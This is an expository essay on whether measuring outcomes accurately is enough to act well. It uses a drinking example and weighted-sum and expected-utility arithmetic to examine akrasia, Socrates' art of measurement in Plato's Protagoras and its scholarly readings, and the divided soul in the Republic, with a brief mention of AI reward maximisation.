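# Whether measuring outcomes accurately is enough to act well: from Plato's Protagoras to AI reward functions

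## The question and the terms it needs

The question of whether measuring outcomes accurately is enough to act well arises in moral philosophy, decision theory and, more recently, the design of AI systems. In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, Socrates answers yes, claiming that people choose badly only because they misjudge the size of pleasures and pains. Decision theorists assign numbers to outcomes and recommend the option with the highest average. Engineers train some AI systems to make one number, the reward, as large as possible over time. In each case the number may be wrong, and whether someone who has the right number will act on it is a separate question.

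### An evening of drinking

Someone is deciding whether to go out drinking. Going out will bring her 6 units of pleasure tonight and 10 units of pain tomorrow, and staying home will bring neither. On these figures, she does better to stay home, since going out totals 6 − 10 = −4 and staying home totals 0. What counts as a unit of pleasure is a hard problem in its own right, so the figures are stipulations for now. Her choice can still go wrong in the forecast of outcomes, the scale, the weights, or the step from verdict to act.

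Suppose that at seven o'clock, when she is rested and cheerful, she expects a hangover of 3 instead of 10. Her total is then +3, so she goes out. She has added correctly, but from a bad forecast. *Why don't we choose what makes us happy?* (Bownds, 2006) summarises a review in which the psychologists Hsee and Hastie trace such errors to people predicting in one state, such as hungry or rested, and living through the result in another.

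The scale is a less obvious source of error. Suppose the evening is a farewell for a close friend who emigrates in the morning. She forecasts her pleasure and pain perfectly, gets −4, and stays at home. If the farewell matters in some way that isn't reflected in her pleasure or pain, her scale omits it, and she may have chosen badly by staying sober. Measuring the hangover more carefully would not have corrected the omission and would only have made her more confident in her choice.

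Or she may foresee the full 10 units of pain but count them at half because they come tomorrow. Her total is then 6 − 5 = +1, and she drinks. Any weight on tomorrow below 0.6 gives the same result. A weight of one half may not be a mistake, since caring a little less about tomorrow is not obviously foolish. But if it is a mistake, better forecasting will not correct it. An observer would also struggle to tell it from a bad forecast, because a drinker who expects only 5 units of pain and counts them in full reaches the same total and makes the same choice.

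The remaining step is from verdict to act. Suppose she forecasts 10, leaves nothing out, gives tomorrow its full weight, concludes that staying in is better, and goes out anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) includes a similar case from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Sam is deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head early the next morning. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be in exactly Sam's position, but if he describes himself correctly, he would learn nothing new from a better measurement.

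A comparison by the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe clarifies the difference. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she likened the relation between practical thought and action to that between a shopping list and the contents of the shopper's basket. An observer who lists what is in the basket and writes "butter" where there is margarine should correct the list. A shopper whose list says "butter" but who comes home with margarine should go back to the shop. Sam is like the shopper in that his reckoning needs no correction.

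### Better judgment and akrasia

An agent's *better judgment* is her overall verdict on which option is better, whether or not that verdict is correct. A verdict on only one aspect of the choice is not enough. For example, someone who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal, knowing that the cereal is healthier, has not acted against his better judgment if he gives taste more weight and thinks the mousse is the better dessert all things considered.

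*Akrasia*, or weakness of will, is freely and intentionally doing one thing while judging that an available alternative would be better. The Greek word means lack of self-control, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, contemporary philosophers have mostly used the adjective "akratic" for single actions rather than a character trait. On Donald Davidson's definition, which much of the later literature starts from, an action is akratic if the agent does it intentionally, believes an alternative is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better.

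Each condition excludes some cases. A woman who drinks gin believing it is water does not drink gin intentionally. If she thinks a snowstorm has closed every road home, she does not believe she can spend the night at home. If she decides over the second glass that a third would be best, she has changed her mind and acts on her judgment when she orders it, however much she disagreed at seven o'clock. Akrasia requires a conflict with the judgment the agent holds when she acts. The action must also be free, so if she could not resist the craving, the case would be one of compulsion.

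### Wrong by whose standard

A *practical error* is a choice that is worse than another the agent could have made. "Worse" can mean at least three things: worse by the agent's own judgment, worse for the agent, or morally worse. Switching between these meanings leads to mistakes in arguments about measurement.

The drinker who expects 3 units of pain from her hangover does what she judges best but is wrong about her own good. Sam acts against his own judgment and presumably against his own good as well. If the 10 units of pain fall instead on a neighbour whom the drinker keeps awake all night, she clearly gains 6 units from the evening but quite possibly wrongs him.

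The standards can also conflict. Emily, an example from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, has always thought she should pursue a doctorate in chemistry, although her talents do not suit the work. Whenever she reconsiders, she discounts her growing restlessness and sadness and concludes that she should carry on. If she quits on impulse, she defies her own judgment but does what is good for her. Jonathan Bennett drew a moral version from Mark Twain, in which Huckleberry Finn judges that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but fails to do it. The judgment rests on the property rights of Jim's owner and ignores Huck's own affection for Jim. Huck is akratic, yet nearly every modern reader thinks he acts rightly.

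In the terms of the drinking example, the fault in Huck's judgment is in the scale, because he leaves friendship out altogether. Emily does notice her unhappiness but gives it too little weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers conclude that an akratic agent can be wiser than her own better judgment. Defenders of the traditional view can grant that Emily makes the right choice and still criticize how she makes it, since she didn't think she had good enough reason to leave.

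Psychologists similarly need to separate different senses of *utility*, a number that someone assigns to an outcome. Hsee and Zhang (2004) follow Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors in distinguishing predicted utility (what people expect to make them happy), decision utility (what they choose) and experienced utility (what does make them happy). For the drinker with the bad forecast, predicted utility is +3 and experienced utility is −4.

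### Weights, scalars and common scales

*Weights* are the numbers that fix how much each consideration counts in an overall score. In the simplest scoring rule, the weighted sum, x₁ to xₙ are the amounts of each consideration that an option contains and w₁ to wₙ are their weights:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

For the evening out, x₁ is tonight's pleasure and x₂ is tomorrow's pain, entered as a negative number:

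- Tomorrow at full weight: u = 1 × 6 + 1 × (−10) = −4
- Tomorrow at half weight: u = 1 × 6 + 0.5 × (−10) = +1

The facts are the same in both lines, but the verdicts are opposite. Omitting a consideration, such as the farewell, is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, so mathematically a failure of scale is a special case of a failure of weights. The two are still worth distinguishing, because someone who sees that her weights are wrong can adjust them, but adjusting the weights on pleasure and pain will not add a friend she never listed.

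According to O'Reilly's *Preference Weights*, weights adjust for the different ranges over which the measures vary and express how much the decision maker cares about those ranges. A business might score a plan on annual profit, which runs from 10 to 50 million dollars, and on the company's image, which has no natural unit. Saying that image matters more than profit does not determine a weight, because it does not specify how much image is being compared with how much profit. Analysts usually also require the weights to add up to one. For the drinker, this changes the weights from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 0.5, and the evening's score from −4 to −2. Home still scores 0 and ranks higher, because only the ratio between the weights affects the ranking.

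Adding the considerations separately also assumes that a unit of pleasure tonight counts the same whatever happens tomorrow. The rule as it stands cannot represent a case where a ruined morning also spoils the memory of the evening.

Before anyone applies weights, the evening is a list of two numbers, (6, −10), and the night at home is (0, 0). The evening is better on one entry and worse on the other, so the lists alone do not determine which option to take. The weighted sum replaces each list with a *scalar*, a single number. Any two scalars can be compared, because either one is larger or they are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out that a theory that gives every outcome a real number therefore makes all outcomes comparable and none infinitely valuable. Some theorists keep the lists and compare their entries in order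 of priority, so that a later entry matters only when the earlier ones are tied. A drinker who ranked promises above pleasure in this way would not break a promise for any amount of pleasure.

Things are *commensurable* when they can be measured on one common scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the options, while a cardinal scale also gives the size of the gaps between them. The drinker needs a cardinal scale, because she can't subtract the morning's pain from the evening's pleasure if she knows only that one would be unpleasant and the other pleasant. Philosophers use *incommensurable* in different ways, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains. Some call two options incommensurable when one is better but nobody could state by how much. Others use the word only when neither option is better and the two are not equally good. The second condition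 is a much bigger problem for a scalar, because any two numbers assigned to the options would wrongly imply that one is better or that they are equal.

### Expected utility

So far the hangover has been certain. When it is not, decision theorists weight each possible outcome by its probability. The *expected utility* of an option with possible outcomes o₁ to oₙ, which have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, is

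EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

The evening is worth −4 if a hangover follows and +6 if none does:

- Probability of a hangover 0.8: EU = 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 6 = −2
- Probability of a hangover 0.5: EU = 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 6 = +1

The second total is +1, the same as when the drinker halved the weight on tomorrow, and the break-even point is again 0.6. A probability and a weight have the same effect in the arithmetic, but they are justified differently. If a diary of past evenings showed her that hangovers follow four times in five, she would have to revise her probability of 0.5. It is much less clear what record would show that tomorrow's pain deserves full weight.

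Under expected utility theory, an agent should prefer the option with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences fit this pattern if they meet certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) specifies that utility here means value according to the agent. The rule therefore requires the agent's preferences to be coherent. Huck, whose utilities come from property law, could satisfy it perfectly by handing Jim over.

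What utility measures depends on what a preference is. Some economists hold that preferences are just choices, or dispositions to choose. On that definition, a person who drinks prefers drinking, so Sam's predicament cannot arise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists understand a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. Whether choices follow preferences is an open question only on this second view.

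### The two questions

Is measuring correctly enough for acting correctly? *Intellectualism* is the view that people always do what they judge best, so that every practical error is an error of judgment. Its defenders say yes, and anyone who takes Sam at his word says no. Much depends on what "measurement" covers. If it means only accurate forecasting, the answer is no, because a drinker can foresee her hangover exactly and still give it too little weight. Socrates' *art of measurement* is the knowledge that compares pleasures and pains correctly, whether near or distant, so it includes giving the hangover its proper weight. The interesting dispute is whether someone who has the forecast, scale and weights right will then act accordingly.

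Can one number safely guide choice when its weights are incomplete, learned or uncertain? For this question, we can assume an agent with no weakness of will, which always takes the highest-scoring option. If it uses the drinker's scale of pleasure and pain, it will miss every farewell party at which the hangover outweighs the fun. A less disciplined agent with the same scale would sometimes go on impulse, much as Emily might leave chemistry. Uncertain weights cause a different problem. If the drinker does not know whether tomorrow deserves full weight or half, her total could be anywhere from −4 to +1, and any single figure would hide her uncertainty about whether to go.

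An answer to one question does not settle the other. Someone can agree with Socrates that people always follow their judgment, yet doubt that any single scale captures what they should be judging. Someone can also hold that only pleasure and pain matter and that both are measurable, yet believe that people sometimes drink more than they judge best.

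## Socrates' argument in Plato's Protagoras

The argument about measurement comes late in Plato's *Protagoras* (351b–358d in the standard page numbering; trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), after a long dispute about virtue. Protagoras, a sophist who teaches for pay, claims that his pupils learn to manage their households and cities well. He also claims that courage is unlike the other virtues, because some ignorant and unjust men are extremely brave. Socrates wants to show that courage is a form of knowledge. He can't do that if fear can override knowledge, since a soldier might then know that he should stand his ground and still run away. So Socrates first tries to establish that a person's knowledge determines what they do.

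### Knowledge as a ruler or a slave

Socrates begins at 351b by asking whether a man who lives pleasantly to the end has lived well. Protagoras agrees only if the man enjoys honourable things, and insists that some pleasures are bad and some pains good. Socrates then says that most people think of a man's knowledge as a slave that passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about (352b–c). He asks whether Protagoras agrees or thinks that someone who knows what is good and bad will always act on that knowledge. Protagoras, who earns his living by teaching wisdom, takes the second view. The only reason he adds is that it would be a disgrace for him, above all men, to think less of wisdom (352c–d).

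Ordinary people, whom scholars call "the many", are harder to persuade. They say that people often know what is best and are able to do it, but do something else because pleasure, pain or some passion has overcome them (352d–e). Sam, who keeps drinking while saying that it would be best to abstain, is an example. Socrates accepts that people like Sam experience something real, but he thinks the many describe it wrongly. He imagines questioning them, with Protagoras answering on their behalf.

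### Pleasure as the only good

Socrates asks why the many call some pleasures of food, drink and sex bad (353c–e). They do so because disease and poverty follow, and they would have no complaint about a pleasure with no bad consequences. Disease and poverty are bad, in turn, because they bring pain and take away other pleasures. Socrates then asks why people call painful things such as military service, cautery and starvation diets good (354a–c). They do so because these things lead to health, the safety of cities, power and wealth, which are good because they end in pleasure or in relief from pain.

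Socrates repeatedly asks the many to name an end other than pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and Protagoras answers for them that they could not. The resulting position is *ethical hedonism*, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself.

The many began by contrasting the pleasant with the good, so it is odd for Socrates to tell them that they pursued only pleasure all along. Storey, in *Sex, Wealth, and Courage*, suggests that their other beliefs commit them to hedonism whether or not they have noticed. They value health and money as means to a good life but have never asked what a good life consists of, and when Socrates presses them, pleasure is the only answer they can give. This fairly exposes what they have failed to think through, but it does not show that no other answer is possible. The drinker whose friend emigrates in the morning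 could reply that she values the friendship, and Socrates would have to start again. He acknowledges this at 355a, where he tells the many that they may still retract if they can name a good other than pleasure.

### Exchanging the names

They don't retract their claim that pleasure and good are the same, so Socrates turns to their account of being overcome. They say that a man does something bad, though he knows it is bad and could avoid it, because pleasure overcomes him (355a–b). If "pleasure" and "good" name the same thing, either word can replace the other, and their account becomes that the man does something bad, though he knows it is bad, because *good* overcomes him.

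Socrates imagines a rude questioner who laughs at this and asks whether the good in the man's action was worthy of defeating the bad (355c–d). It can't have been, because then the man would have made no mistake. The good can be unworthy only if it is smaller or less plentiful than the bad. "Being overcome" therefore means taking a greater evil for a lesser good (355e). Socrates then replaces "bad" with "painful" and similarly concludes that the man accepts more pain for less pleasure.

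In the drinking example, the many believe that someone can accept 10 units of pain to get 6 units of pleasure while knowing both figures. Socrates calls this ridiculous but doesn't say whether he means that the choice is foolish, that it is impossible, or that the description of it contradicts itself.

### The comparison with visual distance

Socrates considers the objection that an immediate pleasure is very different from a later pleasure or pain (356a). He replies that they can differ only in pleasure and pain. He says a person should weigh them all together, near and distant, like someone practised at weighing. She should choose greater pleasures over smaller ones and smaller pains over greater ones, and do an action that brings both only if the pleasures outweigh the pains (356b–c).

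In Lamb's translation, the weigher also puts "the nearness and the remoteness" in the scales, which suggests that nearness has a weight of its own. Wolfsdorf (2006), in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, takes Socrates to mean four heaps: near pleasures, distant pleasures, near pains and distant pains. This reading fits the context better, since Socrates has just denied that nearness matters in itself.

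To explain why people so often choose the near pleasure, Socrates compares them with someone judging size by eye (356c–e). Things of equal size look larger close up and smaller far away. If living well depended on choosing large things and avoiding small ones, a person who trusted this "power of appearance" would keep changing her mind and regretting her choices. The art of measurement would show her the true sizes and end her wavering. Socrates adds that if life depended on choosing correctly between odd and even numbers, arithmetic would save it (356e–357a). He concludes that, since living well in fact depends on choosing correctly among pleasures and pains, people need an art that measures those.

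Apparent height shrinks in proportion to distance. A 10-metre tree 25 metres away fills as much of the view as a 4-metre tree 10 metres away, so it looks smaller than a 6-metre tree standing at 10 metres. Suppose that tomorrow's hangover shrinks by the same factor, so that its 10 units of pain look like 4 from tonight:

- As it looks tonight: 6 − 4 = +2
- As measured: 6 − 10 = −4

The drinker who judges by appearances goes out, then regrets it the next morning, when the hangover is no longer distant. If she measures instead, she counts the hangover at its full 10 and stays at home.

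Anyone who knows the distances to the trees can make the correction by multiplying 4 by 2.5. Socrates gives no such rule for hangovers. He postpones the question of what kind of art this art of measurement is (357b), because his argument requires only that it be some kind of knowledge.

The comparison with eyesight fits an inaccurate forecast of tomorrow's pain better than a low weight on it. A drinker who expects the full 10 units of pain but gives them a weight of 0.4 also reaches +2. Socrates must say that her weight is an error, and he relies on his claim at 356a that near and distant pleasures differ only in amount. Wolfsdorf explains the claim as a distinction between how valuable a pleasure seems to the agent and how valuable it is. This drinker could accept that distinction and still maintain that tomorrow's pain really matters less to her. The comparison with trees doesn't refute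 her, because everyone already agrees that a tree keeps its height as people walk away from it.

### From ignorance to mere belief

Socrates now tells the many that being overcome by pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree" (357c–e). He reasons that people choose badly among pleasures and pains because they lack the art of measurement, which is a kind of knowledge, and that to lack knowledge is to be ignorant. He remarks that the many would have laughed at him if he had said this at the start, but that if they laughed now they would be laughing at themselves. He adds that the three sophists present, Protagoras, Prodicus and Hippias, all claim to cure ignorance, and that the many harm themselves by refusing to pay for lessons.

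All three sophists declare the argument true and accept that the pleasant is good (358a). Socrates then makes a stronger claim than any he has put to the many, that no one who "has knowledge or thought" of a better action, and is free to do it, will do the worse one (358b–c). He defines ignorance as having a false opinion about important matters. He adds that no one willingly pursues what he thinks is evil, and that no one forced to choose between two evils will take the greater when he could have the lesser (358c–d).

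Socrates has so far defended the strength of knowledge, but he now claims that even a false opinion about what is best is enough to determine how a person acts. This full intellectualism rules out akrasia altogether. Socrates then applies the principle to courage. If fear is the expectation of evil, nobody willingly goes towards what he fears, so cowards and brave men must differ in what they think is fearful. Cowardice is then ignorance of what is and isn't to be feared, and courage is the corresponding knowledge (358d–360d). Protagoras nods more and more reluctantly and finally stops answering.

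The premises are easier to assess when those about value (what is good) stand apart from those about motivation (what moves people to act):

| Passage | Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 353c–354e | Only pleasure is good in itself, and only pain is bad in itself. | Value |
| 355b–c | "Good" and "pleasant" name one thing, as do "bad" and "painful". | Value |
| 356a–b | Pleasures and pains differ in worth only by their amount, however near or distant they are. | Value |
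| 356b–c | The action to take is the one whose pleasures outweigh its pains. | Value, or motivation on a disputed translation |
| 356c | Near things look larger than equal things far away. | Appearance |
| 356d–e | Measurement takes away the power of appearance. | Judgment, and also motivation if appearances can move people directly |
| 358b–d | No one who knows or believes that a better action is open to him does a worse one. | Motivation |

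Only the last premise is plainly about motivation, and Socrates states it after he has announced that being overcome by pleasure is ignorance. Most of the scholarly disagreement is about whether he was relying on it earlier.

### What is absurd about being overcome

Wolfsdorf surveys the answers scholars have given since the 1960s. In 1964 David Gallop argued that the absurdity is a logical contradiction. The many say that the man knows his action is bad but is overcome by pleasure. Socrates explains being overcome as ignorance, so their claim implies that the man both knows and does not know that his action is bad. On this reading, the contradiction becomes visible only at 357e, after Socrates has given this explanation.

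Gerasimos Santas argued in 1966 that the absurdity is psychological. He took Socrates to assume *psychological hedonism*, the view that people always pursue what they believe will bring them the most pleasure. If so, no one can knowingly take 10 units of pain for 6 of pleasure. Gregory Vlastos reached a similar conclusion in 1969. M. Dyson, however, thought in 1976 that Socrates merely finds the many's statement silly and never spells out an inconsistency.

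Part of this dispute depends on two Greek verbal adjectives at 356b–c. They may mean that the weightier pleasures "should" be chosen or that they "must" be, because people cannot help choosing them. If Socrates means "must", he has assumed psychological hedonism by that point, as Santas's interpretation requires. C. C. W. Taylor replied that in their other recorded uses in Plato, the words recommend a course of action. Wolfsdorf finds exceptions in Plato's *Gorgias* but still prefers "should", because nothing Socrates has said so far would lead the many to understand the words as "must".

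Wolfsdorf argues that Socrates has shown by 355e, without any premise about motivation, that the many contradict themselves. Saying that good overcomes the man implies that his action contains more good than bad, but calling the action a mistake implies the opposite. In the drinker's case, 6 would have to be both larger and smaller than 10. Wolfsdorf regards the principle at 358c–d as a second, separate reason for rejecting the popular view.

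This makes good sense of the order of the text, but the contradiction arises only if a smaller amount can never overcome a larger one. The many might have meant "overcome" in the sense that a small army sometimes overcomes a large one by surprise. At 355d they concede that the good did not deserve to win, but it could still have won. Sam could also drop the word "overcome" and say only that he is knowingly taking the worse option. Socrates could then answer him only with the principle about motivation.

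### One scale, or one kind of value

Richardson (1990), in *Measurement, Pleasure, and Practical Science in Plato's Protagoras*, denies that Socrates' argument needs all goods to be commensurable, though many readers take the scales at 356b to mean that they are. He points out that neither hedonism nor commensurability implies the other. Someone could hold that only pleasure is good and still find no common measure for the pleasure of wine and the pleasure of a friend's company. Richardson calls his case modest, since he claims only that nothing in the dialogue requires a common scale, not that the idea is absent from it. If he is right, the *Protagoras* does not prove that rational choice needs a single scale.

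His point holds for the exchange of names, where the drinker need only think that the hangover is worse than the evening is good. It is harder to reconcile with the weighing, because Socrates tells people to weigh any pleasures and pains against one another. A balance can work without numbers, but the things in both pans must have weight.

Pasnau (2021), in *Where Socratic Akrasia Meets the Platonic Good*, thinks the argument needs something stronger than commensurability. Everything a person buys in a year has a price in one currency, yet she may find shoes irresistible while knowing that the money would do more good elsewhere. A common scale leaves room for this temptation because the shoes still attract her in their own way. Pasnau argues that the temptation disappears only if the agent sees all value as *homogeneous*, meaning of one kind and differing only in amount. He imagines a nurse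 who offers a blood donor a choice between two needles that work equally well, one almost painless and the other rather painful. Without some bizarre background story, nobody could make sense of choosing the painful one. If every choice looked like that to an agent, akrasia would be impossible for her. David Wiggins and Martha Nussbaum had earlier read the passage similarly.

Pasnau divides the text into two arguments and holds that neither shows that akrasia doesn't happen. At 352b–d Socrates and Protagoras treat knowledge as an ideal that guarantees right action by definition, so a person who acts badly doesn't count as having it. This rules out akrasia only in the few people, if any, who have such knowledge. Starting at 355a, Socrates argues from the premise that all pleasure is of one kind, which rules out akrasia only in people who see every choice they make in terms of that single value.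 Agreeing with hedonism in a discussion is not enough, because a drinker may accept in the afternoon that only amounts of pleasure and pain matter, and in the evening still find her friends' laughter attractive in a way that the absence of a headache never is.

Pasnau's reading seems to conflict with 358b–d, where Socrates says "no one" and explicitly includes people who merely believe, rather than know, that another action is better. Pasnau acknowledges that these lines look categorical. He replies that Socrates' whole argument against the many depends on a condition at 355a, that they can name no good but pleasure, so its conclusion can't apply to everybody. He also suggests that when Socrates says at 358c that giving in to oneself is nothing other than ignorance, he is explaining akrasia as ignorance of what really matters, without denying that it exists. Plato uses the same phrase when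 he writes that the good is nothing other than pleasure, which explains what good things are without denying that there are any. This reading leaves Socrates with a limited and quite plausible argument, but it requires taking his most emphatic sentences more narrowly than they sound.

### The power of appearance

Socrates rejects the many's view that passion overpowers knowledge, so he must explain what happened to Sam another way. On Storey's reading, he explains it by the power of appearance. Storey takes an appearance to be how something looks to a person, whatever that person believes about it. A distant tree, for example, still looks small to someone who knows its height. The Greek word at 356d for what measurement does to appearances means that it deprives them of authority, and Storey observes that this would be an odd way to say that they vanish. After careful measurement, the hangover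 may still look like 4, but the drinker no longer treats that appearance as evidence.

In Storey's account, a person ordinarily believes, correctly, that it is better not to do something, such as eat cake in the morning. When the cake is in front of her, its appearance leads her to believe that eating it is better, and she eats it. Shortly afterwards she returns to her first belief and regrets what she did. She always does what she thinks best at the time, so Socrates can explain the episode without supposing that some force overpowers her judgment.

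On Storey's reading, her first belief gives way so easily because she never understood it. Anyone can see why cake is attractive, but most people can't say what makes health worth having. They experience the choice as one between something pleasant and something good, with no common measure for the two, and wouldn't recognise Socrates' description of it as a choice between pleasure now and pleasure later. Attention also matters, since a soldier watching an enemy's sword come at him has little left for the thought that running away is dishonourable.

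The art of measurement therefore requires knowing which things are good and why, as well as how much of each there is. Storey contrasts it with using a tape measure to learn that a plank is 78 centimetres long and not about a metre, which corrects only a small error. The many make much larger errors about good and bad, comparable to judging size by eye and thinking molehills larger than mountains.

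*Ignorance in Plato's Protagoras* (Liu, 2022) argues that ignorance in the dialogue is a condition in which appearances rule a person's mind, rather than simply a lack of knowledge. Someone who lacks the art of measurement but stays alert to how appearances deceive is therefore not ignorant in this sense, and Liu counts Socrates among such people. A drinker might have no idea whether tomorrow's pain will be 8 or 12, yet know from experience that the pain always seems smaller the evening before. She could allow for that error without being able to measure the pain.

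All these explanations depend on the agent's judgment changing. They fit a drinker who really thinks at nine o'clock that one more glass is for the best. But Sam says *while he is drinking* that it would be better to stop. Socrates must reply that Sam doesn't believe what he says, or believes it one moment and not the next. Nothing in the passage helps an observer distinguish either case from that of a man who sincerely judges that he should stop and keeps drinking anyway.

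### Whose hedonism it is

Scholars have long disagreed about whether Socrates himself accepts hedonism. *Pleasure, Pain, and the Unity of the Soul in Plato's Protagoras* (Mann and de Harven, 2018) lists scholars who think he does, from George Grote in 1865 to Jessica Moss in 2014, and about as many who disagree. Vlastos is on both lists because he changed his mind between 1956 and 1969. Mann and de Harven argue that Socrates never commits himself, because in this kind of conversation the questioner draws out what follows from the other person's answers. Wolfsdorf reports that most commentators now think neither Socrates nor Plato endorses hedonism here. In the *Gorgias*, Plato has Socrates argue against it.

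Socrates' argument against the many requires only that they themselves can name no other good. It matters more what counts as pleasure. In the discussion of courage, Socrates gets Protagoras to agree that going to war is honourable, therefore good, and therefore pleasant (359e–360a). Storey concludes that Socrates has in mind a pleasure in acting well that is quite unlike the pleasures of food and drink and can outweigh the danger of death. If pleasure is that broad, the drinker's loyalty to her emigrating friend might also count as pleasure. Hedonism is then easier to accept, but it is much less clear what the weigher is supposed to weigh.

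### From the right measure to the right act

Even if Socrates is right about value and the drinker has correctly measured the evening at −4, she might still go out. Taylor objected that a person might have the art of measurement and fail to apply it. He thought Socrates shows at most that whoever chooses correctly has the art. It doesn't follow that whoever chooses wrongly lacks it, just as it doesn't follow from "everyone who passed had studied" that everyone who failed had not.

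Clark, in *The Strength of Knowledge in Plato's Protagoras*, tries to show that anyone who has the art of measurement will use it. He avoids psychological hedonism, which he thinks would assume the very thing in dispute, and relies instead on the assumption, common in Greek ethics, that everyone wants to live well. Socrates says that our "salvation" lies in choosing pleasures and pains correctly (357a), which Clark takes to require both having the art and using it. A person who had the art and ignored it would be ruining a life that she wants to go well. But a smoker can want a good life overall and still want a cigarette more at the moment of lighting it, so Clark's assumption makes ignoring the art harder to understand but not impossible.

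Sermamoglou-Soulmaidi (2025), in *The Power of Knowledge in Plato's Protagoras (352a8-358e6)*, defends Socrates by clarifying what he means by knowledge. Critics call his view wildly counterintuitive because people plainly act on desires that are not rational. She replies that he means the art of measurement, which grasps the good regardless of how near or distant it is. She finds it at least plausible that someone with this knowledge would act on it, even against a strong desire, though she grants that Socrates does not develop this position in the *Protagoras*. Her defence removes the easiest counterexamples, since most people who give in to temptation have never seen the later consequences as clearly as the immediate ones. However, it supports only an expectation that people will act on such knowledge, whereas Socrates claimed that they always do, and it does not cover people who have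 only a belief about what is best.

The comparison with eyesight can't show that people who measure correctly will act on the result. Measuring two lines only settles what to believe about their length, but a drinker who correctly measures the hangover still has to turn down the invitation. Socrates needs the further premise that a settled judgment about what is best always prevails over how attractive the alternative looks, and he states it at 358b–d without arguing for it. Clark notes that Socrates has by then stopped addressing the many, who say they have acted against their own judgment. He puts the principle to three sophists instead, just after telling them that it is good for their business, so the many have no chance to reply.

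## Replies in antiquity: Plato's Republic, Aristotle and the Stoics

In the *Protagoras*, Socrates does not defend his principle that people never act against their own judgment. Plato and later philosophers kept returning to it. In the *Republic*, which scholars usually date after the *Protagoras*, Plato divides the soul into parts that can conflict. Aristotle accepts that people act against what they know, but his explanation leaves Socrates partly right. The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, return to the idea of an undivided mind and try to explain inner conflict without parts.

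### The argument for a divided soul

In Book IV of Plato's *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, 1930–37), Socrates asks whether each person's soul has three parts matching the three classes of the city he has described. He then asks whether people use a different part of the soul to learn, to get angry, and to desire food, drink and sex, or do all three with the whole soul (436a–b).

To decide, Socrates relies on the principle that a single thing cannot act or be affected in opposite ways at the same time, with the same part of itself and towards the same object (436b). A man who stands still while moving his hands is no exception, because one part of him rests while another moves. A top spinning on the spot is no exception either, because it is still along its axis and moves at its circumference. Socrates adopts the principle as a hypothesis and agrees that if it proves false, everything he has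 concluded from it would have to be given up (437a).

Socrates counts wanting something and rejecting it as opposites, and he holds that one thing cannot do opposites at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object. Some thirsty people refuse to drink, so the thirst that draws them towards the drink and whatever holds them back must be different things in the soul. The restraint comes from calculation, which Socrates assigns to a rational part, while he assigns hunger, thirst and lust to an appetitive part (439a–d).

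In the *Republic*, Socrates answers an objection that matters a great deal for the *Protagoras*. The objection is that nobody desires mere drink, because everyone desires good things and therefore desires *good* drink. Socrates replies that thirst in itself is for drink, not for good or bad drink (438a–439a). If he means that a thirsty person can want a drink without thinking it good, then desire can move someone without making a pleasure look larger than it is. Scholars disagree about whether he means this.

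Socrates argues for a third part of the soul with a story about Leontius, who was walking up to Athens from its port when he noticed corpses at the place of execution. He wanted to look but was also disgusted, and for a time he covered his face. Then his desire overpowered him, and he ran up to the bodies and told his eyes to take their fill (439e–440a). Socrates concludes that anger can fight appetite, and so he treats anger, or "spirit", as a separate part. He adds that when desires force a man to act against his reason, the man reviles himself, and his spirit sides with reason (440a–b).

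This sounds like the popular view that Socrates ridiculed in the *Protagoras*, and many scholars think Plato divided the soul to make room for akrasia. Wilburn (2014), in *Akrasia and the Rule of Appetite in Plato's Protagoras and Republic*, disagrees. He finds no clear case in Book IV of someone acting against a judgment he still holds. Reason wins when the thirsty people refuse the drink, and again when Homer's Odysseus, whom Socrates uses to separate reason from spirit, restrains his anger and waits for a better revenge. In Leontius, appetite overcomes disgust, but Plato never says what Leontius judged best. Wilburn also points out that a soul with two parts would have been enough to explain akrasia.

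The remark about desires forcing a man contrary to his reason is harder for Wilburn to explain, although it could describe someone whose judgment objects at first and gives way before he acts. In Wilburn's view, appetite in the *Republic* rules people by corrupting their judgment. In Book VIII, for example, a young man from a thrifty household falls in with pleasure-seekers. False opinions take over his undefended mind, and he learns to call temperance unmanly (560b–d). Eventually he insists that all pleasures are alike and deserve equal esteem, and he follows that judgment faithfully, drinking wine one day and dieting on water another (561b–d).

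### Measuring what still looks bent

Book X returns to the comparison with eyesight. The same object looks different in size from near and from far, and looks bent in water but straight out of it. Measuring, counting and weighing help by putting the calculating part of the soul in control (602c–e). The *Protagoras* says much the same. But Socrates now adds that when this part has measured two things and found them equal, they often still appear unequal. He concludes that the part of the soul that disagrees with the measurement must be different from the part that accepts it, since one thing cannot hold contradictory opinions about the same matter at the same time (602e–603a).

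The argument is weakest where it moves from how a thing looks to what some part of the soul believes. A person who knows that a stick in water is straight doesn't try to straighten it, which suggests that no part of her believes it is bent. The step is more convincing for pleasures and pains, because their appearance comes with an urge to act. Socrates' example is a good man who has lost his son (603e–604d). Reason inclines him to bear the loss quietly and work out what to do next, as a player does once the dice have fallen, while grief inclines him to dwell on the loss. He resists his grief better in front of his equals than alone, although being alone presumably doesn't change his opinion of how he ought to behave.

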